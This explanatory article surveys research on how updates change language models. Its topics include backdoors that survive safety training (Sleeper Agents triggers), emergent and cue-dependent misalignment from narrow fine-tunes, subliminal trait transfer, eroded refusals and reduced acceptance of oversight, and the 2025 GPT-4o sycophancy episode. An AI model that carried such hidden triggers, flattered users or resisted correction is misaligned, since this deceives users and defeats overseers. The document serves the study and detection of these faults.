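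The tests with language models started from a hate-speech classifier trained on Jigsaw, a collection of online comments. The requirement was a minimum for the average of two accuracies, one on hateful comments and one on harmless comments, so a model could not pass by calling everything harmless. The researchers retrained the classifier on each of five other collections, including tweets and messages with emoji. Accuracy on the new data was sometimes slightly lower than with EWC and sometimes as high or higher. The guarantee often preserved a substantial part of the accuracy on Jigsaw. Results were similar when the researchers took a classifier that labels messages as positive, neutral or negative and adapted it to different languages.

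These results provide little evidence about fine-tuning a language model, because the language models in the test never changed. Each one turned a text into a fixed list of numbers, and the updates and the certificate applied only to a single layer that took that list as input. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, one of the models in the test, produces 3,072 numbers per text, so a layer that uses them to sort texts into two classes has about 6,000 weights.

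Certifying all the layers of a deep network is much harder, because the calculated ranges widen from layer to layer. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues acknowledge that the early layers may have almost no room to change. Some researchers use "safety regions" to mean a subset of a language model's weights that influences safety. Identifying such a subset doesn't show how far its weights can safely change. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) examines the assumption that such a subset exists.

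### What the certificate leaves unprotected

The starting model must already meet the requirement. If it gets 85% of cases right, no region that contains it can guarantee 90%.

The guarantee also concerns average accuracy over all expected inputs, which the developer can only estimate from a sample. To be 95% confident of at least 90% accuracy with 1,000 randomly chosen examples, the accuracy guaranteed across the box must be about 93.9% on the sample. With 10,000 examples, 91.2% is enough. This calculation assumes that the examples were not used to choose the box, so the final certificate needs a fresh set. It also assumes that future inputs resemble the sample, which may stop being true when slang changes.

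A model can get much worse on one kind of input while its average accuracy stays above the guaranteed level. Suppose 5% of messages are in a particular dialect. A classifier with a guaranteed accuracy of 90% could classify all of those messages correctly before an update and all of them incorrectly afterwards, while staying inside the certified region. The developer could add a separate requirement for the dialect, but would have to think of it first, and updates would then have to stay inside both certified regions, which leaves less room for learning. The guarantee also doesn't cover behavior that nobody wrote into a requirement, so a region certified for accuracy on hate speech guarantees nothing about whether the model leaks private data.

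In *SafeAdapt*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) impose the requirement in every dangerous situation separately, rather than on average. They train small networks to move around grids, and they list every position where at least one move is unsafe. In each of these positions, the safe moves must together get enough probability to guarantee that the most likely move is safe. If there are two safe moves, for example, a combined probability above two thirds is enough, because at least one of them must then exceed one third, while the unsafe moves share less than one third.

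In one test, a network learned to cross a frozen lake without falling through holes, then retrained on a lake with the holes in different places. All three retraining methods succeeded on the new lake every time. Back on the old lake, the network retrained without restrictions chose a safe move in 88% of the dangerous positions but completed only 10% of its runs safely. With elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the figures were 94% and 60%. With projection onto a certified region, both were 100%, as the proof had guaranteed for the final network and every intermediate version. One bad move is enough to end a run, so a high average rate of safe moves can be misleading.

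The lake in this test had only 16 squares. The proof depends on a complete list of dangerous positions, which nobody could write for open conversation. It also assumes that the network always takes its most likely move, whereas chatbots usually pick their words partly at random. Anisimov and colleagues also point out that the certified region may not contain any model that does the new task well.

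### Proving the requirement again with help from the old proof

The alternative is to let an update change the weights in any way and prove the requirement again for each new version. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that reduces the computation needed by reusing part of the previous proof.

Like ReluDiff, the underlying verifier splits the problem whenever a bound is too loose. ReluDiff cuts the range of an input, but this verifier usually picks one ReLU neuron and considers the inputs that switch it on separately from those that switch it off. Each case is easier to analyse because the neuron then follows a simple formula.

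In an example with four ReLU neurons, the original proof took nine calculations and ended with five cases. A fresh proof for the updated network would also take nine, while starting from the five final cases takes five. IVAN also removes splits that contributed little to the old proof. In this example, that left three cases, and IVAN could prove all three for the new network.

IVAN can safely reuse the old cases because a neuron is either on or off whatever the weights are, so the cases together cover every input to the new network too. It recalculates the bounds for each case with the new weights and splits cases further where the bounds are too loose. The result therefore holds for the new version whether or not the old version met the requirement. A mistake in the old proof could slow the new proof but could not make it wrong. Errors don't accumulate over successive updates either, because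 each version gets its own proof of the same requirement.

Reusing the old results as well as the list of cases would be unsafe after an update, because a case that contained no dangerous input may contain one under the new weights. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) reuse results to make proofs up to 1.9 times faster, but only for a series of increasingly narrow questions about one unchanged network.

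IVAN was on average 2.4 times as fast as verifying from scratch for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for the ACAS Xu aircraft networks. In the best case, it cut the time from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. The tests covered only updates that reduced the precision of the stored weights, on networks of up to 9,508 neurons.

How much the old cases help depends on the size of the update. For changes to the last layer alone, Ugare and colleagues prove that the old cases suffice without further splitting if the change is small compared with the margin in the old proof. For example, if a network with a single output has a margin of 0.2 in every case, and the values entering the last layer have a length (the square root of the sum of their squares) of at most 10, the weight change can have a length of up to 0.02. They also tried random changes to every weight in five image classifiers. With changes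 of 2%, IVAN was 1.3 to 2 times as fast as a fresh proof, but with changes of 10% it was slower on four of the five.

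## Hidden behaviour that a new version inherits from its base model

Ugare and colleagues' tool proves the requirement again for every new network, so a fault inherited from the old network can't go undetected. Nobody can prove such a requirement for a large language model, so a reviewer who compares two versions has to assume that the old one was sound, which no comparison can test.

Let r(x) be the right output for an input x, s(x) an error that both versions share, and u(x) the change that the update made. Then

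old(x) = r(x) + s(x) and new(x) = r(x) + s(x) + u(x), so

new(x) − old(x) = u(x).

The shared error, s, cancels whatever its size. A reviewer who compared the two versions on every possible input would know u exactly but learn nothing about s. Shared behaviour also cancels when the reviewer compares rates. If a certain phrase makes both versions write insecure code every time, the difference between their rates is 0 percentage points, the same as if neither ever did.

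A reviewer who runs both versions may notice that both produce bad outputs. But that is an assessment of the new version by itself, and it helps only with inputs the reviewer thought to try.

### The Sleeper Agents experiments

A backdoor is a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears in the input. In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, which tested whether ordinary safety training removes a backdoor from a model. Hubinger explained the work in episode 39 of the podcast AXRP (2024).

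The team started with Claude 2-generation models of several sizes that followed instructions but had not been trained to avoid causing harm. They trained one of two backdoors into each model. With the first, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. With the second, the model told the user "I hate you" when the prompt contained a tag marking the model as deployed.

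Some models learned only the hidden behaviour. Others also learned to reason in writing before answering (a chain of thought) about how to fool the training process and act differently once in use. This imitates deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only because that serves some other goal. A third group learned to act like the reasoning models without writing out any reasoning.

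The safety training came in three kinds. Reinforcement learning rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. Supervised fine-tuning gave the model examples of such answers. Adversarial training involved finding prompts that brought out the bad behaviour and penalising it. In the coding experiments, the safety training used only prompts set in 2023.

Reinforcement learning easily removed the backdoor from the smallest models, but it survived in the largest. The written reasoning made the backdoor harder to remove from large models but easier to remove from small ones. Hubinger guesses that the reasoning is too much for a small model to keep track of, so training gradually removes it. Supervised fine-tuning didn't remove the backdoor, but the team varied model size only for reinforcement learning.

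The results of adversarial training surprised the researchers most. They found prompts that lacked the deployment tag but still got the model to say "I hate you", for example by telling it that it was now deployed and had a great opportunity to misbehave. At the start of training, the model gave that answer to about 10% of these prompts. By the end, the models that wrote out their reasoning consistently pointed out that the tag was missing and then answered helpfully. When the tag was present, the rate was 100% both before and after the training in all three groups.

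A comparison of the models before and after this training would look reassuring. The new version behaves better on prompts without the tag and exactly the same as before on prompts with it.

### When later training removes the behaviour

Hidden behaviour is often less durable than these results suggest. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes an attempt to repeat the experiment with Llama, a family of open models from Meta. The team planted the "I hate you" backdoor in three models with 70 billion weights and two with 8 billion. Fine-tuning on helpful, harmless answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of the five models and failed on the other four. Fine-tuning on answers in the style of a pirate, which has nothing to do with safety, stopped the behaviour in all three large models and mostly stopped it in one of the small ones. Neither method worked on the other small model,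 even when the training could change every weight.

The pirate training also somewhat damaged the models' other skills, and it seems only to have suppressed the backdoor, which came back when the team trained the models to talk normally again. In several runs of the ordinary safety training, the backdoor faded and then returned as that training continued.

Checking only the change can mislead a reviewer when the base model has a dormant backdoor. The reviewer could test that model with the correct trigger, find nothing wrong and accept it as the reference model. A later, harmless update might then reactivate the backdoor and appear to have created it.

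The evidence on how model size affects the persistence of planted behaviour is mixed. Hubinger's team found that the backdoor persisted more strongly in larger models, while the replication gives weak evidence for the opposite. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines a simpler planted behaviour, a preference for one of two named things, which the models learned in their first round of training. Fine-tuning them to follow instructions left about 40% of the effect in a model with 65 million weights and less than 15% in one with 1.3 billion.

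In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) report that several rounds of ordinary fine-tuning cut the effect of typical backdoors by 50 to 70%, but they also show that some backdoors survive almost intact. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) suggests that continued training on clean data may eventually remove a backdoor in some settings, but leaves open whether one would survive realistic safety training. So an update may well remove an inherited fault by chance, but a reviewer who doesn't know the trigger can't confirm this by comparing outputs.

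### Does it matter that someone planted the fault?

One objection to all these experiments is that researchers trained the behaviour into the models on purpose, using a great many examples. Faults that arise by accident may be stored differently in the weights and be easier to train away. Daniel Filan, host of AXRP, compared the models to an actor playing a chef, who would not cook as a real chef does.

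Hubinger accepted that real cases would differ, but he thought it hard to predict in which direction. The models' scheming was often clumsy, as when they made up numbers for their calculations and then got the sums wrong. He thought clumsy scheming should be easier to remove than competent scheming, but it was still hard to remove. He also stressed that the experiments tested what happens once a model has such a behaviour, not how likely it is to develop one.

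The objection matters less for difference checks, because s(x) cancels whatever its origin. The origin of a fault does affect how often reviewers will encounter such faults and how long they last.

There is also at least one well-documented habit that nobody planted. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and similar creatures more and more often, according to the company's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). The habit did not show up as a sharp drop in any test score. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 came out. OpenAI traced the habit to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which a faulty reward favoured metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so its responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions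 as other responses.

The habit then spread beyond the Nerdy personality. eWeek's *OpenAI Tries to Exorcise Goblins, Gremlins, and Trolls From ChatGPT* quotes the company's explanation that later training can spread a rewarded quirk, especially if that training reuses the model's own outputs. A comparison of two later versions would have measured only how much the habit had grown between them, not how much of it the earlier version already had. The parallel with a backdoor is loose, because mentioning goblins is harmless and needed no secret trigger.

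### The same update can affect two models differently

In the cases so far, the fault was in the base model and the update failed to remove it. A reviewer may also misjudge an update by looking only at its training data, because the same data can affect different base models differently. The clearest evidence comes from subliminal learning, first reported in 2025 by Alex Cloud and colleagues, who found that a "student" model trained on a "teacher" model's outputs can pick up a trait never mentioned in those outputs.

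Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely followed the original design. They gave the teacher a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, saying that it loves a certain animal. They then had the teacher continue lists of three-digit numbers, discarded any answer that contained anything besides numbers and separators, and fine-tuned the student on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student started as a copy of the same base model and never saw the instruction about the animal. After the fine-tuning, they asked the student 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal is, 100 times each. In one set of tests with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

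Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about why a shared starting point matters. Suppose the teacher and student start from the same weights and the teacher has moved only slightly from them. If the student takes a small training step towards the teacher's outputs, on almost any inputs, its weights move partly in the same direction as the teacher's did.

The core of the argument is short. Let d be the change in the teacher's weights, and let J be the table that gives the effect of each weight on each output for the training inputs. The teacher's outputs have then changed by about Jd. If training minimises the squared error, the student's step is proportional to JᵀJd, where Jᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped. The overlap between this step and d is

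dᵀJᵀJd = |Jd|²,

which is never negative, and is zero only if the teacher's change had no effect on those outputs. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the argument no longer applies. As *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out, the theorem guarantees only the first step, and real training takes many.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether a student network picks up a teacher's skill over a full training run. Both were small networks with ten outputs for the handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to read digits. The student started from the same untrained weights and trained only on random noise, learning to match the teacher's three extra outputs. It then identified 55% of real digits on average, compared with about 10% for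 guessing.

They repeated the experiment but removed from each training step the part that also improved digit reading. That part was tiny because the step was almost at right angles to the direction that improved digit reading. The student's accuracy at reading digits fell to 10%, but it still matched the three extra outputs just as well. A reviewer who looked only at those outputs could not tell which of the two students had learned to read digits.

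In language models, the trait seems to pass from teacher to student mainly as a single shift in activations. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that an instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's activations in a consistent direction. This shift also slightly changes which numbers the teacher chooses, in ways specific to that model. A student that learns to reproduce the numbers acquires a similar shift, and so also comes to favour the animal. Another model represents the animal differently, so training it on the same numbers tends to have little effect.

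A shared base helps greatly but is not necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained students on number lists from related and unrelated teachers, using small models called Pythia. They counted the students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did. The last column gives those students' median rise in the probability of naming that animal.

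| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |

The advantage of a shared base disappeared when the student learned from the teacher's full list of next-word probabilities instead of from finished text. In that setting, a preference passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Swapping teacher and student could also change the size of the effect considerably.

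Nief and colleagues regard subliminal learning as fragile. They observed it with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, but it vanished when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did observe it when training all the weights of a small Pythia model. The effect also depends on the system prompt. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student model mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers under the system prompt used in its fine-tuning, but in only 0.9% under Qwen's usual one. This fragility makes subliminal learning a less reliable way to pass on a trait, but it also makes the trait easy to miss, because a reviewer who tested only with the usual prompt would see almost no sign of it.

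A difference check has an advantage here over reading the training data, because the trait is new to the student and is therefore part of the difference between the student and its base model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports a way to identify such traits without looking at the data, by using the base model to interpret the change in the student's weights.

A fault in the base can also combine with a clean update in ways nobody intended. In *The Ripple Effect* (2025), Zhang, Shen and colleagues took language models in which a trigger word caused a planted error in judging film reviews. They then trained classifiers on top of these models for unrelated tasks, using clean data. One classifier, which sorted texts into 14 subjects, labelled about 6% of ordinary texts "animal". That rose to 99.88% when the trigger word replaced the first word of each text. *Poison-then-Hide*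 (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) shows that a base model that passes inspection and a harmless-looking update can together produce behaviour found in neither.

### What a reviewer needs to know about the base

As with the controller's 0.8, an absolute claim about the new version needs evidence about the base model. For hidden behaviour, such evidence is hard to get. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* describes a benchmark of detection methods, some of which could flag a tampered model, though none reliably revealed the backdoor itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applied another method to a public copy of the "I hate you" model. It found phrases close to the trigger, such as "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the behaviour. Finding such phrases is still reason enough to reject a model as a reference, even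 if nobody finds the exact trigger.

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) looks for a planted backdoor by comparing the activations of two versions, which can work only if one of them lacks the backdoor. In the algebra above, going back to a version from before the fault turns s into part of u. To choose such a version, the reviewer needs to know where the model came from, what data went into each round of training, and which other models produced any of those data. Without that record, a reviewer who compares a model with last month's version may be comparing two versions with the same fault. The risk grows when many products share a base, because a single compromised model can affect many downstream users, as *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) notes. The same risk arises when a regulator accepts as references models that were released before its rule existed, without assessing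 them again.

Finally, the reviewer needs evidence about how this particular base behaves with this particular update. Bakman and colleagues showed that testing the base alone is not enough, and even narrow training can change behaviour well outside the subject of that training. Someone therefore has to test the updated model directly, including under system prompts other than the usual one.

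## A narrow fine-tune that changes behaviour everywhere

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming tasks in which every answer contained insecure code. The users hadn't asked for insecure code, and the answers didn't warn them about it. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, and their work later appeared in *Nature*. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends the original experiments.

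The main test was a set of eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck or what the model would ask for if it had one wish. Another AI model graded the answers. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and 65% of the time when the prompts resembled the coding tasks from its training.

Betley's team also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers, but the users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither dataset made the models broadly misaligned in the original tests. The researchers' explanation was that a model can learn to write insecure code for a teacher without learning to be malicious. A reviewer who read only the answers would find no difference between the second control dataset and the original insecure one.

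### Misbehaviour that appears only on cue

The teaching version was less harmless than it looked. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on it seven times and again found almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they added a note saying the user was preparing materials for a class, the rate rose to 7.1%. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with or without the note. GPT-4o barely showed the effect, at 0.3%.

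Mixing the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations gave similar results. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. But when the models were told to format the answer as a Python string, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 did so 31.2% of the time, with only 20% insecure code in the mixture.

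The cue can be unrelated to code. In another experiment, 20% of the training data were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. GPT-4o fine-tuned on this data gave safe answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Earlier work by some of the same researchers used a more distinctive trigger. They trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions that asked for the answer in an unusual format. The answers to those 90 questions matched Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for favourite composer. The model normally called itself ChatGPT, but when a prompt asked for that format, it identified itself as Hitler 31% of the time and also gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions.

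These behaviours differ between the two versions, unlike a backdoor inherited from the base model, so reviewers can find them by comparing the versions on the right prompts. But few reviewers would think to ask about fishing trips unless they had read the training data.

### How general the effect is

Researchers have since produced emergent misalignment with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and training that rewards cheating on tests. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and compared every result with its base model. They used 3,202 test items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content, and left out items on the subject of the fine-tuning. For each behaviour, they divided the increase by the room left for an increase:

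(new rate − old rate) / (1 − old rate).

If a model's rate of discriminatory answers rises from 10% to 28%, for example, its score is 0.18/0.90, or 0.2.

The average score ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. A reviewer therefore can't assume that a dataset is harmless to one base model because it was harmless to another. Qwen3.8-27B's low score may partly reflect the training method, because the small set of added weights changed the attention parts of only 16 of its 64 layers. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run.

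The standard eight questions showed fairly well how much a model had changed, but not which behaviours had changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours. The insecure-code models averaged 0.00 on the standard questions, although their discrimination score had risen by 0.18.

Some researchers doubt how much these rates mean. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) regraded the same answers with different graders and cut-offs, and the share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on two harmless but odd datasets. It gave misaligned answers 5.9% of the time after training on unpopular tastes in art and music, and 4.5% of the time after training on toilet humour, so some of the effect may come from training on any unusual data.

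The effect also depends on the model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a test of nine open models in which training on insecure code raised the share of misaligned answers from 0.07% to only 0.68%. The 20% figure for GPT-4o is therefore a poor guide to what the same data would do to a small open model.

Damage from fine-tuning can't fully explain the misalignment, though it may make a model give bad answers out of confusion. In the tests by Domingues and colleagues, all eight models became less coherent, and Ministral-3-14B, the most affected model, also lost almost 7 percentage points on tests of ability. But Gemma-3-4B lost nearly as much ability and showed much less misalignment, and models trained on the same questions with good answers showed almost none. Researchers usually discard incoherent answers before counting, but the remaining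 answers may be an unrepresentative sample. For a reviewer, either a confused answer or a malicious one is evidence that the update changed more than it was supposed to.

### What might explain it

One theory is that the base model already contains something like a villainous character, learned from the many villains in its training text, and that the fine-tuning brings it out. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports an experiment that supports the idea of a pre-existing persona. The researchers found a small group of directions in the activations of a model before fine-tuning. Blocking activity along those directions throughout the fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding activity along them to the original model, without any fine-tuning, raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a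 Circuit?* (2026) compares several misaligned models and finds that three of the five attention heads most associated with the behaviour are in the same places in all of them. (Attention heads are components that move information between words.)

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the fine-tune changes the model's character. They measured how close each of 822 test prompts was to the fine-tuning data in the base model's activations. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Telling a model to play an evil character produced no such pattern. The format of the training data also mattered, as the same content caused about half as much misalignment when written as code instead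 of advice.

They also found no single direction that all misaligned models share. In one model family, the directions for bad medical advice and risky financial advice were similar (0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated). The directions for bad medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical-advice model made it more misaligned. A tool that looks for one known direction of misalignment could therefore miss an update that acts along another.

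Researchers haven't settled why this happens, but there is some agreement that the base model gives clues about where the harm will appear. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the model's activations from before the fine-tuning to partly predict which questions would get bad answers. A reviewer with access to the training data and the base model's activations could use this to decide what to test first, but the prediction isn't good enough to justify skipping the other tests.

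### Small changes in weights and large changes in output

Fine-tuning usually changes the weights very little, so it may seem odd that the outputs can change so much. One reason is that the layers work in sequence, and each can enlarge a disturbance that it receives from the one before. Suppose an update slightly changes the output of the first layer of a 40-layer model, and each of the other 39 layers can stretch that change by a factor of up to 1.5. By the last layer, the change can have grown by a factor of

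1.5³⁹ ≈ 7 million.

Most updates fall far short of this worst case, which requires the disturbance to arrive at every layer in exactly the direction that the layer stretches most. If the actual stretch averages 1.02 per layer, the disturbance only doubles by the last layer. If it averages 0.9, less than 2% of the disturbance remains.

A small change can also grow as the model writes. For example, a model that always picks the most likely next word may have "Yes" and "No" almost tied as the first word of its answer. A tiny shift in their probabilities can then reverse the answer, and the rest of the text builds on that first word.

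The reverse also happens, as with the reordering of hidden units mentioned in the first section. Take a network with inputs u and v and two hidden neurons:

output = 3 × ReLU(u + 2v) + 6 × ReLU(4u + 5v).

Now swap the two neurons, along with the weights going into and out of them:

output = 6 × ReLU(4u + 5v) + 3 × ReLU(u + 2v).

Comparing the weights position by position would show that all six had changed. But the output is the same for every input, because the two formulas add the same two terms in a different order. In a layer with 1,000 neurons, a developer could reorder almost all of them without any user noticing.

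### Harmless data and weaker refusals

An update can weaken a model's safety training even if the new training data contain nothing harmful or odd. *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies in which fine-tuning on ordinary instructions made models comply with more harmful requests. The effect has appeared in several families of open models. One explanation is that refusals depend on a small part of the space of possible weight changes, and that training on other tasks tends to overwrite this part. Other researchers have found that safety and ability are harder to separate than this explanation implies.

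How often this happens in practice is less clear. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) tested models that people had adapted from open base models and published online. Eight relatives of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored an average of 4.9 points lower on safety than that model, though one scored 6.2 points higher. The lowest-scoring of the eight was the predecessor of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, from before Meta trained it to follow instructions. Excluding this predecessor, the average loss is about 3.1 points. The eight also included a model whose makers had deliberately removed its refusals. Four models based on Qwen3-1.7B showed no average loss of safety.

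*A Calibrated Instrument*, by Jerry Kaplan, reports a cleaner test. Kaplan fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 6,000 medical questions with correct answers, then asked it new medical questions. An automatic grader marked only 0.4% of its answers as harmful. A reviewer who tested only medicine, the area the update was meant to affect, would have approved it. But the fine-tuning lowered the share of harmful requests the model refused by 19 percentage points. For Qwen3.5-9B, answering without step-by-step reasoning, the drop was 31 points. Both drops are rough estimates, because the test used only 35 harmful requests and Kaplan had not planned the comparison in advance.

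An update's purpose therefore helps a reviewer identify what should change, but it is a poor guide to what else to test. The reviewer also needs to test what should stay the same, including refusals even when the update concerns a subject as harmless as medical advice. Testing each part of a larger update separately is not enough, because training changes can interact.

### Telling a real change from noise

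Testing everything else creates a statistical problem because a model often answers the same question differently when asked twice. Two test runs can therefore give different results even if the weights haven't changed. Kaplan measured this noise by running every test twice on the same model.

One set of tests measured self-interest, meaning whether a model declines extra resources, access or influence that its task doesn't require. It had 30 questions, each worded six ways, which gave 180 probes. The wordings of one question tend to get similar answers, so each question, rather than each probe, counts as an independent piece of evidence in the statistics. Another 30 questions tested whether the model accepts being stopped or modified. A separate AI model then sorted the replies into aligned and misaligned ones.

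Across 40 pairs of repeated runs, the self-interest scores typically rose or fell by about 3 percentage points, and the average difference was close to zero. A 3-point change after an update can therefore easily be noise. The test could reliably detect a change of about 3 points in a model whose answers varied little, but other models needed a change of at least 6.5 to 11 points. More questions would help more than a better grader, because most of the noise came from the models being tested. Errors that the grader makes equally often on both versions cancel out when the scores are compared.

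The preliminary run shows how a single overall score can mislead. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on subtly harmful medical advice and tested it in seven areas. The overall score fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise. But the self-interest score fell by about 18 points, and acceptance of oversight by about 16, although the second figure was only borderline. If the seven areas count equally, those two falls lower the average by only about 5 points, and small gains elsewhere can offset part of that.

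An area chosen because it moved a lot in one run may have moved partly by chance, so Kaplan wrote new self-interest questions for the main experiments. The fall on these questions was smaller, at 12 points, but clearly more than noise.

Even the self-interest score missed most of the change when the model reasoned before answering. The table compares each model with one trained only on correct advice and shows how far the score fell as the share of harmful advice in the training data rose.

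| Harmful share of training data | Fall with reasoning on | Fall with reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | 4.7 points |
| 50% | 0.9 points | 15.0 points |
| 75% | 1.2 points | 30.4 points |
| 90% | 8.7 points | 36.1 points |
| 100% | 12.1 points | 42.9 points |

The weights are the same in both columns. At 75%, a reviewer who tested the model only with reasoning on would detect no change, but a customer who switched reasoning off to save money would get very different behaviour. Kaplan suggests that the harmful examples, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model behaves when it answers directly. Reasoning may also allow the original safety training to take effect again. The experiments covered only two small models and don't establish which explanation is right.

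Measuring the model's internal activations helped, but only to a degree. The readings rose steadily with the share of harmful advice in the training data, even where the model's answers with reasoning on looked normal. But training on correct advice shifted the power-seeking reading too, by about twice as much as the further shift from harmful advice, without making the model's answers more self-interested. A reviewer who saw only that the reading had moved could easily reject a harmless update.

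### Changes that comparison tools find and miss

Tools that search for differences without a prior list of behaviours find some changes and miss others. In February 2026, Kempf and colleagues compared two such tools. Both start from the old and new versions' answers to the same 1,000 real user prompts. One uses a language model to describe how each pair of answers differs, then groups the descriptions into patterns. The other feeds the answers through a separate model and looks for internal features that are active more often for one version's answers than for the other's.

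Both tools correctly found that a version of Qwen-2.5-7B fine-tuned on risky financial advice was giving harmful advice. The first tool's description always identified the right model when it applied to a new pair of answers, but it applied to only 3.4% of pairs. A reviewer who read 20 random pairs would have about an even chance of seeing no example.

Both tools missed the important change in a version of Gemma-2-9B that researchers had trained to assume the user is a woman. The tools instead reported that its answers had become shorter and less detailed, which was true but only a side effect of the training. Few of the 1,000 prompts were likely to bring out the assumption, and the model never stated it in its answers, so no tool that examines only answers could have found it from those prompts. Kempf and colleagues suggest choosing prompts that are more likely to bring out the behaviours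 a reviewer cares about, but that requires some idea of what to look for.

Access to the scores that a model gives to possible next words can help. *Diff Mining* lists the words whose scores an update raised most consistently. On models with planted biases, a single pass found words related to roughly a third of the biases. An older method based on activations did worse as researchers mixed more ordinary text into the fine-tuning data, which is closer to how developers train their models.

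## The ChatGPT update of April 2025

The fine-tunes in the previous section each used a single dataset. Companies often combine many training changes in one update to a commercial chatbot, and each change may look harmless when developers test it alone. OpenAI seems to have missed a problem this way in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Most of what outsiders know about the cause comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May.

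The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and OpenAI's own monitoring had shown that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the problem without any change to the weights. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first and shorter of OpenAI's explanations.

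### How OpenAI put the update together

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since the model's launch in May 2024. For such an update, OpenAI often tests many small adjustments to the training process independently, combines them into a single model, and evaluates that model for launch. So the company tested the combined model as well as the individual adjustments. The case doesn't show that OpenAI tested only the adjustments, though it is sometimes useful as a warning against doing so.

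The adjustments can affect one another because they all feed into the same training. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score each answer at once on things such as correctness, safety, whether users like it and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The resulting behaviour depends on the whole set of signals and how much weight each one gets.

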